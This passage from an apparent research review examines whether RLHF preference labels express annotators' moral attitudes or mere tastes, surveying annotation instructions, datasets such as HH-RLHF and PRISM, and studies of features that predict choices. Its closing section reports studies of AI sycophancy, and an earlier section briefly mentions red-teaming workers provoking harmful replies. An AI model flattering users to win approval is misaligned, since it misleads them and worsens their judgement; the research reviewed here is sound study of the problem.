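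If a developer decided that the language model should refuse whenever no response scored above zero, the comparisons would not justify that threshold. Including a refusal among the responses that annotators compare would help. If they prefer it to both announcements, the developer learns that they think refusing is better. But they might think so because the announcements are badly written, and they could think refusing is better without thinking that the announcements are wrong.

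Some interfaces let people reject both responses. The public voting site Arena added a "both are bad" button in April 2023. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, model its use with a threshold. If q_A and q_B are the qualities a voter perceives and t is the lowest quality she will accept, she presses the button when

max(q_A, q_B) < t

The threshold provides a fixed reference point, which comparisons alone do not. With the threshold, adding 10 to both qualities changes the prediction unless the threshold also rises by 10.

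People's threshold for an acceptable response seems to move over time. Chen and colleagues studied about 1.26 million votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of unchanged models. On average, 17.1% of the votes were "both are bad", and for the same pair of models this share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In fourteen pairs that people judged often in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. It also rose among repeated votes by the same person on the same pair. The stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend in 2024. Chen and colleagues conclude that people became harder to satisfy as AI improved.

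A rise this steady is unlikely to reflect growing moral disapproval. A voter can press the button because both responses get a date wrong, because both are dull, or because the voter objects to helping with the request at all, and the vote looks the same in each case. Developers mostly don't train on such absolute verdicts. According to Lambert, they sometimes collect ratings of single responses, but almost everyone trains on comparisons and keeps the ratings as supplementary data.

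### Annotator identities and written reasons

Researchers could learn more if they knew which labels came from the same person, or if annotators explained their choices. The table lists the marks of a moral attitude and what each kind of record could reveal about them. "Ordinary labels" are labels with no information about who supplied them.

| Mark | Ordinary labels | Labels with annotator identities | Written reasons |
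|---|---|---|---|
| Aversion to the act | Only that people like one response less than another | Whether one person's preference recurs | Whether she objects to the act or to the wording |
| Grounds in harm or cooperation | Their effect on average, if pairs vary them separately | Their effect on one person, if she sees such pairs | Often, if she explains herself accurately |
| Endorsement | Nothing | Weak evidence, if her choices stay the same over time | Sometimes, if she defends a rule or disowns it |
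| Same judgement in similar cases | Nothing about any individual | Good evidence, if prompts exchange the roles | Sometimes, if she states a principle |
| Wanting others to agree, and readiness to argue | Nothing, unless the responses concern other people's attitudes | The same, but for one person | Seldom, unless someone asks |
| Wanting to keep the attitude | Nothing | Almost nothing | Seldom, unless someone asks |
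| Guilt, resentment or hostility | Nothing | Almost nothing | Sometimes, if she uses the language of blame |

Written reasons are most useful for identifying which feature led to the choice. In the robot example, "because it picks up the large box" would identify that feature. Hwang and colleagues collect such explanations and train the reward model so that features matching the stated reason account for the choice. Their reward models were up to 1.5 times as accurate as the alternatives when test conditions differed from those in training.

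People don't always know why they chose something, or even what they chose. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose between AI responses and explain their choices. On four trials per person, the explanation page showed the response the participant had rejected and labeled it as the one they had selected. Participants didn't notice 91% of these swaps. One participant had chosen an answer that explained how Lucifer came to be associated with the planet Venus. When the page showed the other answer, which described Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

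Wu also cites earlier experiments on moral and political attitudes, in which people noticed between a third and a half of the swaps. Perhaps people keep better track of their moral views than of their opinions about unfamiliar text, but the experiments differ in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive. Even in the moral and political experiments, participants missed at least half of the swaps.

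An annotator can also give an accurate reason without revealing the attitude behind it. The annotator who disapproves of response A might write "it gives away the sister's secret", but so might the one who is only applying the privacy rule. A researcher would learn more about the annotator's attitude from a comment like "I would be ashamed to send this".

### Do only the choices matter?

A developer might reply that none of this matters for training. The algorithm uses the labels, not what annotators felt, so the same labels processed in the same way produce the same model. The developer could add that if people with moral attitudes and people with mere likings would choose differently in some comparison, collecting that comparison will capture the difference in the labels. If the two groups would never choose differently, the distinction doesn't affect what people choose, so a model trained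 to produce those choices doesn't need to reflect it.

The constant in the Bradley–Terry formula seems to strengthen this reply. The comparisons don't determine the overall level of the scores, but the ideal trained model doesn't depend on that level. Adding *c* to every score for a prompt multiplies each exp(r/τ) in the exact solution to the training objective by exp(c/τ), and this factor cancels when the probabilities are normalized.

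Once the labels and the algorithm are fixed, the annotators' attitudes can't affect the model any further. But developers can't tell from the labels which comparisons to collect, how to combine the labels of people who disagree, or what to let individual users change.

Averaging annotators' choices is easier to justify for mere likings than for moral attitudes. Suppose that 60 of 100 annotators prefer a formal tone and 40 a casual one. If the developer must pick one tone, going with the majority is reasonable, and the other 40 are only slightly annoyed. Now suppose that 60 prefer the response that helps the user tell the sister's secret, and 40 prefer the one that doesn't. If the 40 think telling is wrong, they are objecting on behalf of the sister, who has no vote. The developer may still side with the majority, but needs a better reason than that more people liked the response.

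*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) argues that the right way to combine labels depends on the annotators' role. If annotators apply the developers' judgements to new cases on the developers' behalf, disagreement is mostly noise and a majority vote is usually enough. If annotators provide evidence of what a community thinks, developers should preserve the spread of opinion, because that is what they are trying to measure. If annotators have authority to decide as representatives of the public, developers need a procedure that is fair to those whose views lose.

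Coyne therefore recommends separate pipelines for different kinds of questions. Developers could settle matters of tone themselves, consult community standards about offensiveness, and seek binding public input on whether a model should take sides in political controversies. This division depends on the kind of question and only indirectly on the annotator's state of mind. Developers would still have to separate matters that a single "B is better" judgment combines.

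The distinction also matters for personalisation. If some users like a formal tone and others a casual one, developers can give each the tone he prefers. Personalisation doesn't answer a moral objection, because an annotator who objects morally to response A minds what the model writes for other people. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, describe a proposal called "personalisation within bounds", under which users can adapt a model as long as they don't violate certain community values. They point out that comparisons don't let annotators separate their personal preferences from their views of the public good, so developers can't tell from the labels which preferences should set the bounds.

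People's descriptions of what they want, in their own words, can reveal some of the difference between moral attitudes and mere likings. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed 1,500 such descriptions from 75 countries and found that people often distinguish what a model should do by default from what it should do on request. Someone who wants no emojis by default but would allow them on request is treating emojis as a matter of taste, while someone who thinks a model should not help betray a confidence even on request probably isn't. But her objection doesn't automatically become a rule for everyone. Someone who believes families should have no secrets also has a moral view, and developers might reasonably refuse to impose it.

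The reasons behind a set of choices can affect what a model does in new cases. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained one copy of a language model on documents that explained certain cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, by affordability, and another copy on documents that explained them by pro-American values. They then trained both copies on the same statements of those preferences. The affordability copy went on to prefer cheaper items in areas such as art and transport, while the other copy favoured pro-American positions on political questions.

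The developer can fairly say that the explanations were training data too, but would then be conceding that the choices alone were not enough to determine which value the model would follow. It is less clear how far the method extends to realistic cases. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a related method whose effects tended to disappear after further training in reasoning. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports better transfer from reasons than from examples alone in small-scale tests, one of which involved a rule about putting final answers in a box. That rule is about formatting, so the benefit of giving reasons does not seem to be limited to moral values.

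These experiments concern which value explains a set of choices, but it also matters whether annotators hold that value as a moral view or merely as a liking. If they merely like honest responses, a developer can let users turn honesty off, and the annotators' preference gives no reason to stop the model from helping a user deceive someone else. If they think deception is wrong, the developer has some reason to restrict both. The advice to collect comparisons in which the two groups differ is good, but to follow it a developer must first work out where they would differ, for instance when a user asks for flattery or for help lying to a third person.

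## The question annotators are asked

A researcher who wants to know whether moral attitudes lie behind a set of preference labels should start with the instructions, because annotators answer a question that somebody else wrote. An annotator asked which response she would enjoy more may leave her moral views out of her answer. If she is asked which response is more harmful, she may answer correctly without minding the harm.

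Two of the best-documented sets of instructions date from 2022 and concern models that are long out of date. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes how Anthropic collected the HH-RLHF dataset, where "HH" stands for "helpful and harmless". *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Two more recent datasets are PRISM, presented in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024), and Community Alignment, presented in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025). Anyone can take part in Arena, a public voting site also known as LMArena.

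| Dataset | Who answers | Prompts | How they answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | US crowdworkers, about 20 of whom supplied some 80% of the data | Their own | Choose one of two responses and say how strongly they prefer it |
| InstructGPT | About 40 contractors who passed a screening test | Mostly requests from OpenAI's customers | Rate each response from 1 to 7, then rank four to nine of them |
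| PRISM | 1,500 paid participants born in 75 countries | Their own, including some about values and controversies | Move a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" for each of up to four responses |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 paid annotators in five countries | Some preset, some their own | Choose one of four responses |
| Arena | Anyone who visits the site | Their own | Choose one of two responses, a tie or "both are bad" |

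Much less is known about current commercial models. According to Lambert, companies and their data suppliers agree on complex instructions with many priorities and special cases. But as of 2026, nobody had released an open model with all its human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

### Instructions to paid workers

Anthropic divided the work into two tasks. In the helpfulness task, workers asked a model for help with anything they liked and chose the "more helpful and honest" of two replies at each step. In the red-teaming task, they tried to provoke the model into behaving badly and chose the more harmful reply. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) explains how Anthropic then trained a preference model to give lower scores to the replies that workers had marked as more harmful.

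Bai and colleagues did not want to prescribe what "helpful" and "harmless" mean, and mostly let workers interpret the words "as they see fit". But they told workers that lying isn't helpful, and their longer instructions called an invented air fare a terrible response and said that the model should never condone obviously bad or illegal behaviour. If two replies were equally unhelpful, or both had serious problems, workers were to press a button near the middle of the scale. Bai and colleagues left out comparisons with the weakest strength of preference, so a worker's objection to both replies could disappear from the data.

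A worker could answer the red-teaming question without disapproving of anything, even though it sounds like the more moral of the two. Her job was to make the model say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things", and *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* reports that people enjoyed it. Someone who has spent half an hour trying to get a model to plan a bank robbery may be delighted by the more harmful reply. The word "harmful" also covered more than wrongdoing, since Anthropic suggested in a message to experienced workers that they treat factual errors about important matters as harmful. A worker who marks the more harmful reply is therefore judging whether one of the usual grounds for moral disapproval is present. She need not be averse to the reply or have any view about whether giving it would be wrong.

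OpenAI's contractors ranked responses to requests that other people had written, so they first had to work out what each customer wanted. In its instructions for the final evaluations, OpenAI defined "helpful", "truthful" and "harmless". Its definition of "harmless" included treating people with kindness and respect as well as not damaging equipment. For borderline cases, it told the contractors to ask themselves which output they would "rather receive from a customer assistant". This question is about what they would want as customers, even though it follows a page of guidance about harm.

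The contractors also recorded whether each output "expresses moral judgment". That describes the output, and a contractor with no moral views could answer it correctly. OpenAI had earlier asked whether outputs were potentially harmful, but Ouyang and colleagues dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the outputs. They evidently understood it as a request for a prediction.

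### Ratings without guidelines

Kirk and colleagues gave PRISM's participants no guidelines about what makes a response good. They asked each person to hold six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to them or representing their values, and two about something controversial in their community. A participant might ask about abortion, read four short replies from different models and rate each with a slider.

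With a prompt like that, a rating near "Terrible" could easily come from moral disapproval, but it could also come from irritation at a model that refused to answer or a belief that the reply was badly argued. People can judge an essay on abortion by its quality rather than its position. Afterwards, participants rated the importance of possible reasons for preferring one model, from very unimportant to very important. These reasons included how well the response was written, its safety and the participant's values, so the answers are better evidence than the slider of why someone chose a model.

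Community Alignment's annotators chose whichever response they preferred, but from an unusual set of responses. Zhang and colleagues point out that people can't show a preference for something they are never offered. The researchers tested 21 models on everyday prompts and sorted the responses by two dimensions from research on values around the world. One dimension contrasts traditional and religious values with secular ones, and the other contrasts economic and physical security with self-expression. In 60–80% of cases, a set of four responses from the same model contained none that leaned towards tradition, or none that leaned towards security.

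For the dataset, they therefore had a model write several responses at once, which were meant to represent diverse values. Someone who writes "I'm struggling with a loss" might see one reply that draws on faith and another that doesn't. This gives annotators with different values a reason to choose differently. But they are still asked which reply they prefer, and a religious annotator can prefer the faith-based reply for herself without thinking that anyone should offer it to a stranger.

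Arena's voters are unpaid volunteers who write their own prompts, which Kirk and colleagues describe as largely about coding and other tasks. A voter who wanted a working program can usually tell which response served her better. Some voters are presumably just testing the models, but they too are comparing how well the models perform.

### Reporting someone else's standard

A paid annotator may choose a response because she likes it, because she morally approves of it, or simply because she believes the guidelines favour it. The philosopher of law Joseph Raz gave an example of how a statement based on someone else's principles can sound like the speaker's own judgement. A man who eats meat is at a dinner party and tells his vegetarian friend that he shouldn't eat a certain dish because it contains meat. The man sees nothing wrong with eating meat, and is telling his friend what follows from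 the friend's principles. In the same way, an annotator who marks a response as worse may be telling her employer what follows from the employer's principles.

Such a report states a belief, as the detective's list does, and the annotator can correct it by rereading the guidelines. So even if expressivists are right about moral judgements, a label that looks like a moral judgement may not come from a desire-like attitude.

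The instructions for InstructGPT show how much the ranking standard can change without any change in annotators' morals. OpenAI first told contractors labelling training data to prioritize helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness, then told them to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness in most cases for the final evaluations. Suppose a landlord asks for a letter that will frighten a tenant into leaving, and one output is an effective threat while the other politely declines. A contractor who follows the instructions would rank the threat first when labelling training data and the refusal first in the final evaluations, even if her opinion of landlords who threaten people stayed the same.

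OpenAI also selected its contractors partly for agreeing with its researchers, with a rough cutoff of 75% agreement on comparisons and on identifying sensitive text. Both companies answered workers' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat. A worker who asked a question there was probably trying to find out what the employer wanted, since she wouldn't need to ask which reply she liked. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their labels reflect the instructions, the fact that the work was paid, and who was paying for it. They describe the model as aligned partly to their own preferences.

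But guidelines don't settle everything. OpenAI's training contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and Anthropic's workers agreed with its researchers only about 63% of the time. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) reports low agreement in several projects that had tried to make their guidelines prescriptive. Some of the disagreement must be carelessness. In other cases the instructions don't cover the comparison, and the worker has to rely on her own taste, her sense of right and wrong, or a guess about what the researchers would say.

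Even she may find these hard to separate. If the guidelines tell her to prefer outputs that treat people with respect, she may use her own indignation to tell which output is disrespectful, much as a tea taster uses his palate for an employer whose tea he wouldn't drink. Her moral attitude then helps to produce the label, but the label still records her judgement of which output better meets the company's standard. If she fully agrees with that standard, the label also matches her own moral judgement.

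Paid annotators can still give their own judgements rather than report what a guideline says. PRISM's participants earned £9 an hour but had no standard to apply. Zhang and colleagues checked that annotators were paying attention and audited their written explanations, which gave them a reason to answer carefully without telling them which answer to give. Kirk, Bean and colleagues recommend that researchers state whether they want annotators to apply a prescribed standard or use their own judgement.

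### Consumers and citizens

Even an annotator who uses her own judgement can answer either as a consumer or as a citizen. The philosopher Mark Sagoff drew this distinction in *The Economy of the Earth* (1988), a critique of economic approaches to environmental policy. He asked his students about Disney's plan to build a ski resort at Mineral King, a wild valley in California. Few wanted to visit the valley as it was, and many said they would enjoy the resort, yet almost all thought building it would be wrong. Sagoff concluded that people want things as consumers but judge as citizens what their community should do.

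He accused economists of a category mistake because they treated these judgements as further wants and tried to measure them by what people would pay. In his view, a citizen who opposes the resort is stating an opinion that may be right or wrong and that others can ask her to defend. He compared asking how much she would pay to stop the resort to deciding a trial by asking jurors how much they would pay for each verdict.

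Economists can reply that by "preference" they mean only a ranking, which can reflect any motive. Kenneth Arrow distinguished people's tastes from their values in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), and he intended his theory to apply to rankings that include their standards of fairness. Harsanyi's ethical preferences are another example. The students also don't need two separate selves. A student may most want the valley to stay wild but still prefer skiing there to staying away if the resort exists anyway. That student can answer yes to "Would you go?" and no to "should they build it?" because the first question is only about what to do once the resort is there.

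This reply shows that one ranking can include both wants and moral judgements, but it doesn't answer Sagoff's complaint that a ranking leaves out the reasons people would give each other. The reply also supports the most important point for preference labels, that an answer about one part of the ranking may reveal nothing about the rest. For example, the annotator who thinks it wrong to write either announcement for the sister's school still has to pick one, and her label leaves out her view about what models should do.

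Expressivists can accept Sagoff's distinction, even though he thought of the citizen's judgement as a belief and they think of it as an attitude. They can say that the citizen's attitude is about what people in general should do and that she is ready to defend it to others, whereas someone who only wants to ski is not making any claim on other people.

A good fit to the Bradley–Terry formula is no evidence that the annotator wanted what she chose, because the formula can fit both a contractor's reports about OpenAI's guidelines and a voter's likings. Liu and colleagues, however, treat a preference label as the outcome of a comparison that reflects "an underlying latent utility".

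Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale object, much as Sagoff does, that comparisons mix personal preferences with views of the public good. Their argument rests on the format of the data, and they don't estimate how often the two would lead to different labels. The problem can be avoided while still using pairs of responses, though. A developer could show the same pair twice and ask first which response the annotator would rather receive, then which one a model should give to anybody who sends that prompt.

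PRISM comes closest to doing this. Before the conversations, participants imagined instructing a language model how to behave and described the characteristics they believed it should always have. They also rated how important it is for models in general to be factual, creative and so on. These general priorities were only weakly correlated with participants' later ratings of their favourite model on the same qualities, and with their stated reasons for preferring it. We would expect this if people answered the survey more as citizens and judged the conversations more as consumers. But Kirk and colleagues mention more ordinary explanations, such as differences between models and conversations. For example, someone who thinks creativity is unimportant in general may still care about it after asking for a poem. The instruction to imagine directing a model is also ambiguous, since some participants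 may have pictured a personal assistant rather than a model that everybody uses.

### Which datasets invite a moral judgement

None of the five projects asked people whether giving a response would be wrong. Arena comes closest to asking people to judge responses as consumers. Community Alignment offers people choices between values but asks only what they prefer. PRISM invites people to discuss moral questions but doesn't ask them to judge the replies morally. Its survey does ask what a model should do, but "it should be brief" is as valid an answer as "it should never deceive anyone".

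Comparisons about harm come closest to inviting a moral judgement. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale suggest that "helpful" is about usefulness and "harmless" about norms, with "honest" in between. An annotator who marks a reply as more harmful in HH-RLHF has at least considered harm, which is one of the things that make acts wrong. OpenAI's evaluation instructions also direct contractors' attention to kindness, respect and harm, but those who follow them may be reporting OpenAI's priorities rather than their own.

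Who writes the prompt also matters. On Arena, in PRISM and in HH-RLHF, people judge replies to their own requests. A person who thinks it wrong to reveal a sister's pregnancy is unlikely to ask for help doing so, unless she is red teaming and only pretending to want it, so the people who ask will mostly be those who see nothing wrong with it. Someone who objects is more likely to see such a request if another person wrote it, as with the customers' requests in InstructGPT and the preset prompts in Community Alignment. In InstructGPT she would have had to put helpfulness first when labelling training data. In Community Alignment she could choose the reply that protects the sister, but she could record that choice only as a preference.

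## Which features of responses predict the choice

Given the same instructions, one annotator may look for honesty and another for a clear layout, and neither may know afterwards what decided their choice. Researchers can't observe this directly, but they can compare thousands of chosen and rejected responses to find features that predict the choice. The strongest predictors they have found mostly concern layout, directness and relevance.

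### From pairs of responses to features

Researchers often choose features in advance, such as length or politeness, and measure whether annotators favour them. This can't reveal a feature that nobody thought to test. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) instead used a program to find the features and then a language model to name them. They studied seven datasets, including HH-RLHF, PRISM, Community Alignment, Arena and a collection of Reddit comments with users' votes.

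The researchers' method has three steps. First, an embedding model turns each response into a list of 1,536 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The researchers subtract one response's list from the other's. The result contains information about how the two responses differ, but people can't interpret it directly, so the researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that is trained to rebuild the difference from only a few numbers. The network has 32 features and uses about four of them for an average pair, so each feature tends to capture one recurring difference. A feature's value is positive if response A has more of some quality, negative if B has more, and zero if the pair doesn't differ in that way.

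These features come without names, so in the second step a language model reads five pairs in which a feature has a high value and proposes a description, such as "uses emojis". Another model then reads 300 other pairs and judges which response fits the description better. If its judgements don't match the feature's values better than chance, the researchers drop the feature.

Neither step uses the labels. Together they give a dataset's measurable preferences, meaning the features that differ between paired responses, so that labels could in principle show a preference about them. The third step brings in the labels to find the predictive features. For each feature the researchers fit

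P(A chosen) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) is the curve from the Bradley–Terry formula, z is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in word count, and α is a constant. The number β then measures how well the feature predicts the choice when the two responses are equally long. Without the term for length, headings might look popular only because long responses tend to have them.

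Movva and colleagues report each effect as a change in win rate. On Arena, Markdown formatting (headings, lists and bold type) has an effect of +19%. If response A has more of this formatting than response B, A's predicted chance of winning is 19 percentage points higher than if B has more, roughly 60% against 40%.

The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as those about mathematics and code, so we can learn little from their results about how much annotators value correctness. They also found only correlations, so annotators might choose formatted responses because they like formatting, or because the models that format heavily also write better advice. A language model trained on the labels can learn the formatting in either case.

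### What the responses let annotators choose between

Which features predict the choice depends heavily on the responses participants are shown, as PRISM and Community Alignment illustrate. Both projects gave participants the same instruction, to start conversations guided by their values. PRISM's responses came from 21 different models, and Movva and colleagues found that they differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question at all. In Community Alignment, one model wrote the responses to represent diverse values, and they are similar in style but differ in content. One might bring up the environment and another social justice, or one might suggest practical steps and another a change of outlook.

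In PRISM, a person with strong views about social justice might have rated four responses that took the same position on it. Her ratings could then have reflected only how well each response was written.

In *Value Imprint*, an early attempt to count the values in preference data, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) sorted 6,501 texts from HH-RLHF by hand into seven categories. About 37% went under information seeking and 31% under wisdom and knowledge, but only 3% under justice and human or animal rights. The researchers agreed well on the categories, but they sorted chosen and rejected texts alike, so the figures describe what the conversations were about, not which values led annotators to choose a response. An annotator who cared a great deal about justice would have had few chances to show it, and even then both responses may have been equally fair.

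*Value Drifts* (2025) directly compares the chosen and rejected responses in HH-RLHF and in UltraFeedback, another popular dataset. It finds that they take much the same stance on contested issues, and that most pairs differ instead in length, tone or writing style.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, estimated how often moral matters come up. They sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of three datasets and used a language model to find those in which the user makes a claim, which left 41,787. A moral or interpersonal claim appeared in 18.1% of those from Arena, 30.2% of those from Community Alignment and 12.6% of those from HH-RLHF. Factual claims were more common, at 86.4%, 59.4% and 91.7% respectively, and one example could contain both kinds.

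These are shares of the filtered examples. If each sample reached the full 50,000, only about 5–7% of its examples contained moral or interpersonal claims. But a conversation can raise a moral question even if the user makes no moral claim. The user who wants help telling their parents about the sister's pregnancy claims only that she is pregnant and that she said so in confidence. The filter would classify these as factual claims, though an annotator could strongly object to one of the responses on moral grounds.

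The datasets are also large enough that even a small share can contain many useful pairs. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) searched six public datasets for pairs in which one response was clearly closer to a given value than the other. They started with 66 values from the constitution Anthropic wrote for its models, dropped 17 for lack of examples, and found 4,000 pairs for each of the other 49, without using any pair twice. These six datasets therefore contain at least 196,000 pairs that differ clearly in some value, but not all of these values are moral, and the count doesn't show why annotators chose as they did.

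### Lists, directness and sustainability

The table gives some of the effects that Movva and colleagues found. The last column is the share of pairs in which the responses differed in the feature.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Headings, lists and bold type | +19% | 45% |
| Community Alignment | Concrete suggestions, without turning the question into an ethical or social critique | +36% | 24% |
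| Community Alignment | Prose instead of a list | −48% | 16% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasis on sustainability | −34% | 13% |
| PRISM | Informative answer of several sentences instead of a brief reply or refusal | +44% | 23% |
| HH-RLHF | Direct advice instead of clarifying questions | +7% | 24% |
| HH-RLHF | Uncertainty or deflection instead of a specific answer | −14% | 23% |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7% | 10% |

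Some preferences depend heavily on the setting. Flippant jokes help a response on Reddit and Arena but hurt it in HH-RLHF, and PRISM's participants dislike the informal tone that Arena's voters enjoy. The same person could easily have both preferences, since a joke that suits a forum may be unwelcome in an answer about a religious question.

The preference for lists looks like a taste. It is the strongest effect in Community Alignment, but also the one on which individuals differ most. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs. Letting a model learn each person's preference about this one feature slightly improved its predictions of that person's other choices. Nothing in these findings suggests that people who like lists think badly of those who don't.

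The preference for concrete suggestions is harder to interpret, because the feature combines giving suggestions with avoiding moral commentary. Suppose someone asks how to book a cheap flight to the Italian Riviera. One response compares airports, and another asks whether tourists are ruining the coast. An annotator who picks the first may want to know about airports. She may also find moral commentary annoying, or object on moral grounds that it is disrespectful to preach to someone who only asked about flights. The effect of +36% could include all of these reasons.

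The examples suggest that Community Alignment's annotators rejected responses about sustainability because the users hadn't asked about the environment. One user wanted ideas for an elegant outfit for a formal event, and the annotator chose a response that recommends a classic tuxedo over one that urges the user to rent something or shop second-hand. Another user, a beginner, wanted to build a website, and the rejected response starts with the environmental impact of web hosting. Of all the results, this one is the easiest to misread as a sign that the annotators care little about the environment, or are even hostile to environmentalism, but 75% of them place themselves in the political centre or on the left.

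The effect varied somewhat with annotators' political views. The effect of mentioning food did too, so this kind of variation isn't a reliable sign of moral disagreement. Mentioning sustainability can even help when it suits the topic. One annotator who chose a response about a historic paella restaurant in Barcelona cited its local and sustainable ingredients as a reason.

Developers need to know about this because a reward model may learn from the annotators' choices to score responses lower for mentioning sustainability, even when a user asks how to cut a factory's emissions. Few of the annotators believe that mentioning sustainability makes a response worse.

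### How much the features explain

Movva and colleagues used AUC to measure how well their features predict choices. AUC is the probability that a model gives response A a higher chance of winning in a pair where the annotator chose A than in a pair where she chose B. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The 32 features averaged 0.672 over five datasets, while a reward model with full access to the text averaged 0.766. An earlier version of the study, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, found that five to ten simple concepts accounted for much of what embeddings could predict.

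The average combines very different results from different datasets. The features achieved 93% of the reward model's improvement over guessing on Arena, but only 30% on HH-RLHF. The full embeddings also did poorly on HH-RLHF, with an AUC of about 0.65 against the reward model's 0.79, so most of the missing information was absent even before the researchers reduced the embeddings to 32 features. That information could concern anything that embeddings represent badly, such as whether a reply follows from what the user said three turns earlier. The gap therefore doesn't show that the features missed moral judgement, even though HH-RLHF is the dataset in which workers compared responses for harm.

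The features also partly match the reasons annotators gave. Some of Community Alignment's annotators explained their choices, and Movva and colleagues had a language model compare 5,000 of these explanations with the features active in each pair. The explanation mentioned at least one active feature in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for features picked at random from the inactive ones. For example, "The list format helps me" would match the feature for lists. The comparison ignored direction, so praise for mentioning the environment would match a feature described as avoiding the subject. People can also be wrong about their reasons, as Wu's experiment with swapped responses showed. Still, the match makes it more likely that the program found differences that annotators noticed.

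### Intended and unintended features

HH-RLHF's designers wanted models to learn helpfulness and harmlessness. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) tested whether a reward model did so by comparing an open-source reward model trained on other data with a version also trained on HH-RLHF. GPT-4 Turbo marked every text in the dataset for 19 features. Helpfulness and harmlessness were the "target" features, and the other 17, including eloquence and positive tone, were "spoilers" that a model might learn by accident. The researchers then estimated how many points each feature added to a text's score when the others stayed the same.

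Before training on HH-RLHF, the reward model scored harmless texts 0.85 points lower than harmful ones. Afterwards it scored them 2.09 points higher, a substantial change given that scores ranged from about −8 to 6. The bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 points to 0.81. The labels therefore reflected more than a preference for good writing. However, the workers who produced them had been asked about harm by their employer, and may have recognised it without minding it.

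Training raised the reward model's agreement with the human choices from 57% to 74%. Some of the labels in the remaining 26% of pairs may be doubtful. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the annotator in only 34% of the pairs where the reward model disagreed with the annotator both before and after training, compared with 86% of the pairs where the reward model agreed both times.

GPT-4 Turbo's marks for helpfulness and harmlessness favored neither response in 73% of all pairs. The marks were yes or no, so they would have missed a difference between a fairly helpful answer and a very helpful one. But many annotators evidently had to choose between responses that were about equally harmless, and something else must have determined their choices. The remaining 27% is still more than 43,000 pairs, which helps explain how the dataset could change the treatment of harm so much even though the responses in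 most pairs differ little in values.

Revel and colleagues also had a small language model rewrite 1% of the texts in a different tone without changing their meaning. The reward model's agreement with the annotators fell by three percentage points. When a chosen text became less positive, for instance, the odds that the reward model would switch to scoring it below the rejected text rose by 13%. A reward model's scores can therefore depend on a cheerful tone as well as on harm.

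Real datasets seldom show which of two features matters more when they conflict, because they weren't designed to include such conflicts. For *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) created them by writing responses with the help of GPT-4o. For a question such as whether family is important, they produced answers that leaned towards opposite values and rewrote each in 16 styles, which varied in length, reading difficulty, confidence and warmth. They then gave six models a profile of an imaginary user and asked which answer the user would prefer. In the most revealing pairs, one answer matched the user's values but not their preferred style, and the other did the reverse.

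Without instructions on which mattered more, all six models followed style more often than values, by an average of about 33 percentage points. The preference for style remained when the researchers cut the profile from around 200 statements about values to four, the same number as for style. This makes it less likely that the models favored style only because they overlooked the relevant value in a long list.

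This evidence comes from models, so it doesn't show that the people who supplied preference labels also put style first. Four of the six were general-purpose language models acting as judges, and their preference for style could have come from any part of their training. The design would work just as well with human annotators, and it would avoid the problem that honest answers in ordinary data are often also well formatted. If an annotator kept choosing the answer she agreed with, even when it was cold and long-winded, that would at least show that content mattered more to her than style.

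### Choosing flattery

People sometimes choose things they would rather not want. A likely example in preference data is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. But *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites an international survey by Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale in which people describing the AI they would like mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value.

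People often prefer sycophantic responses in experiments. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that participants rated sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality than other responses, although the sycophantic ones worsened their judgement. This happened both when people read about imaginary situations and when they talked to a model themselves. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6% wanted to keep talking to the sycophantic one.

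The reasons people gave are more informative than their choices. Those who picked the sycophantic AI were especially likely to report that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but no more likely than the others to report that it gave the most useful advice. Those who picked the challenging AI more often thought its advice was the most objective. Many people therefore seem to have known that they were choosing company more than advice.

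People's liking for agreement apparently has a limit. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants slightly disliked a chatbot that the researchers had made more sycophantic than an ordinary model. The ordinary model may already have flattered people about as much as they like.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for the same tendency in actual preference labels. They used a language model to grade how much each response agreed with the user's claims, then checked whether chosen responses agreed more than rejected ones. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which the chosen response agreed more, minus the share in which it agreed less.

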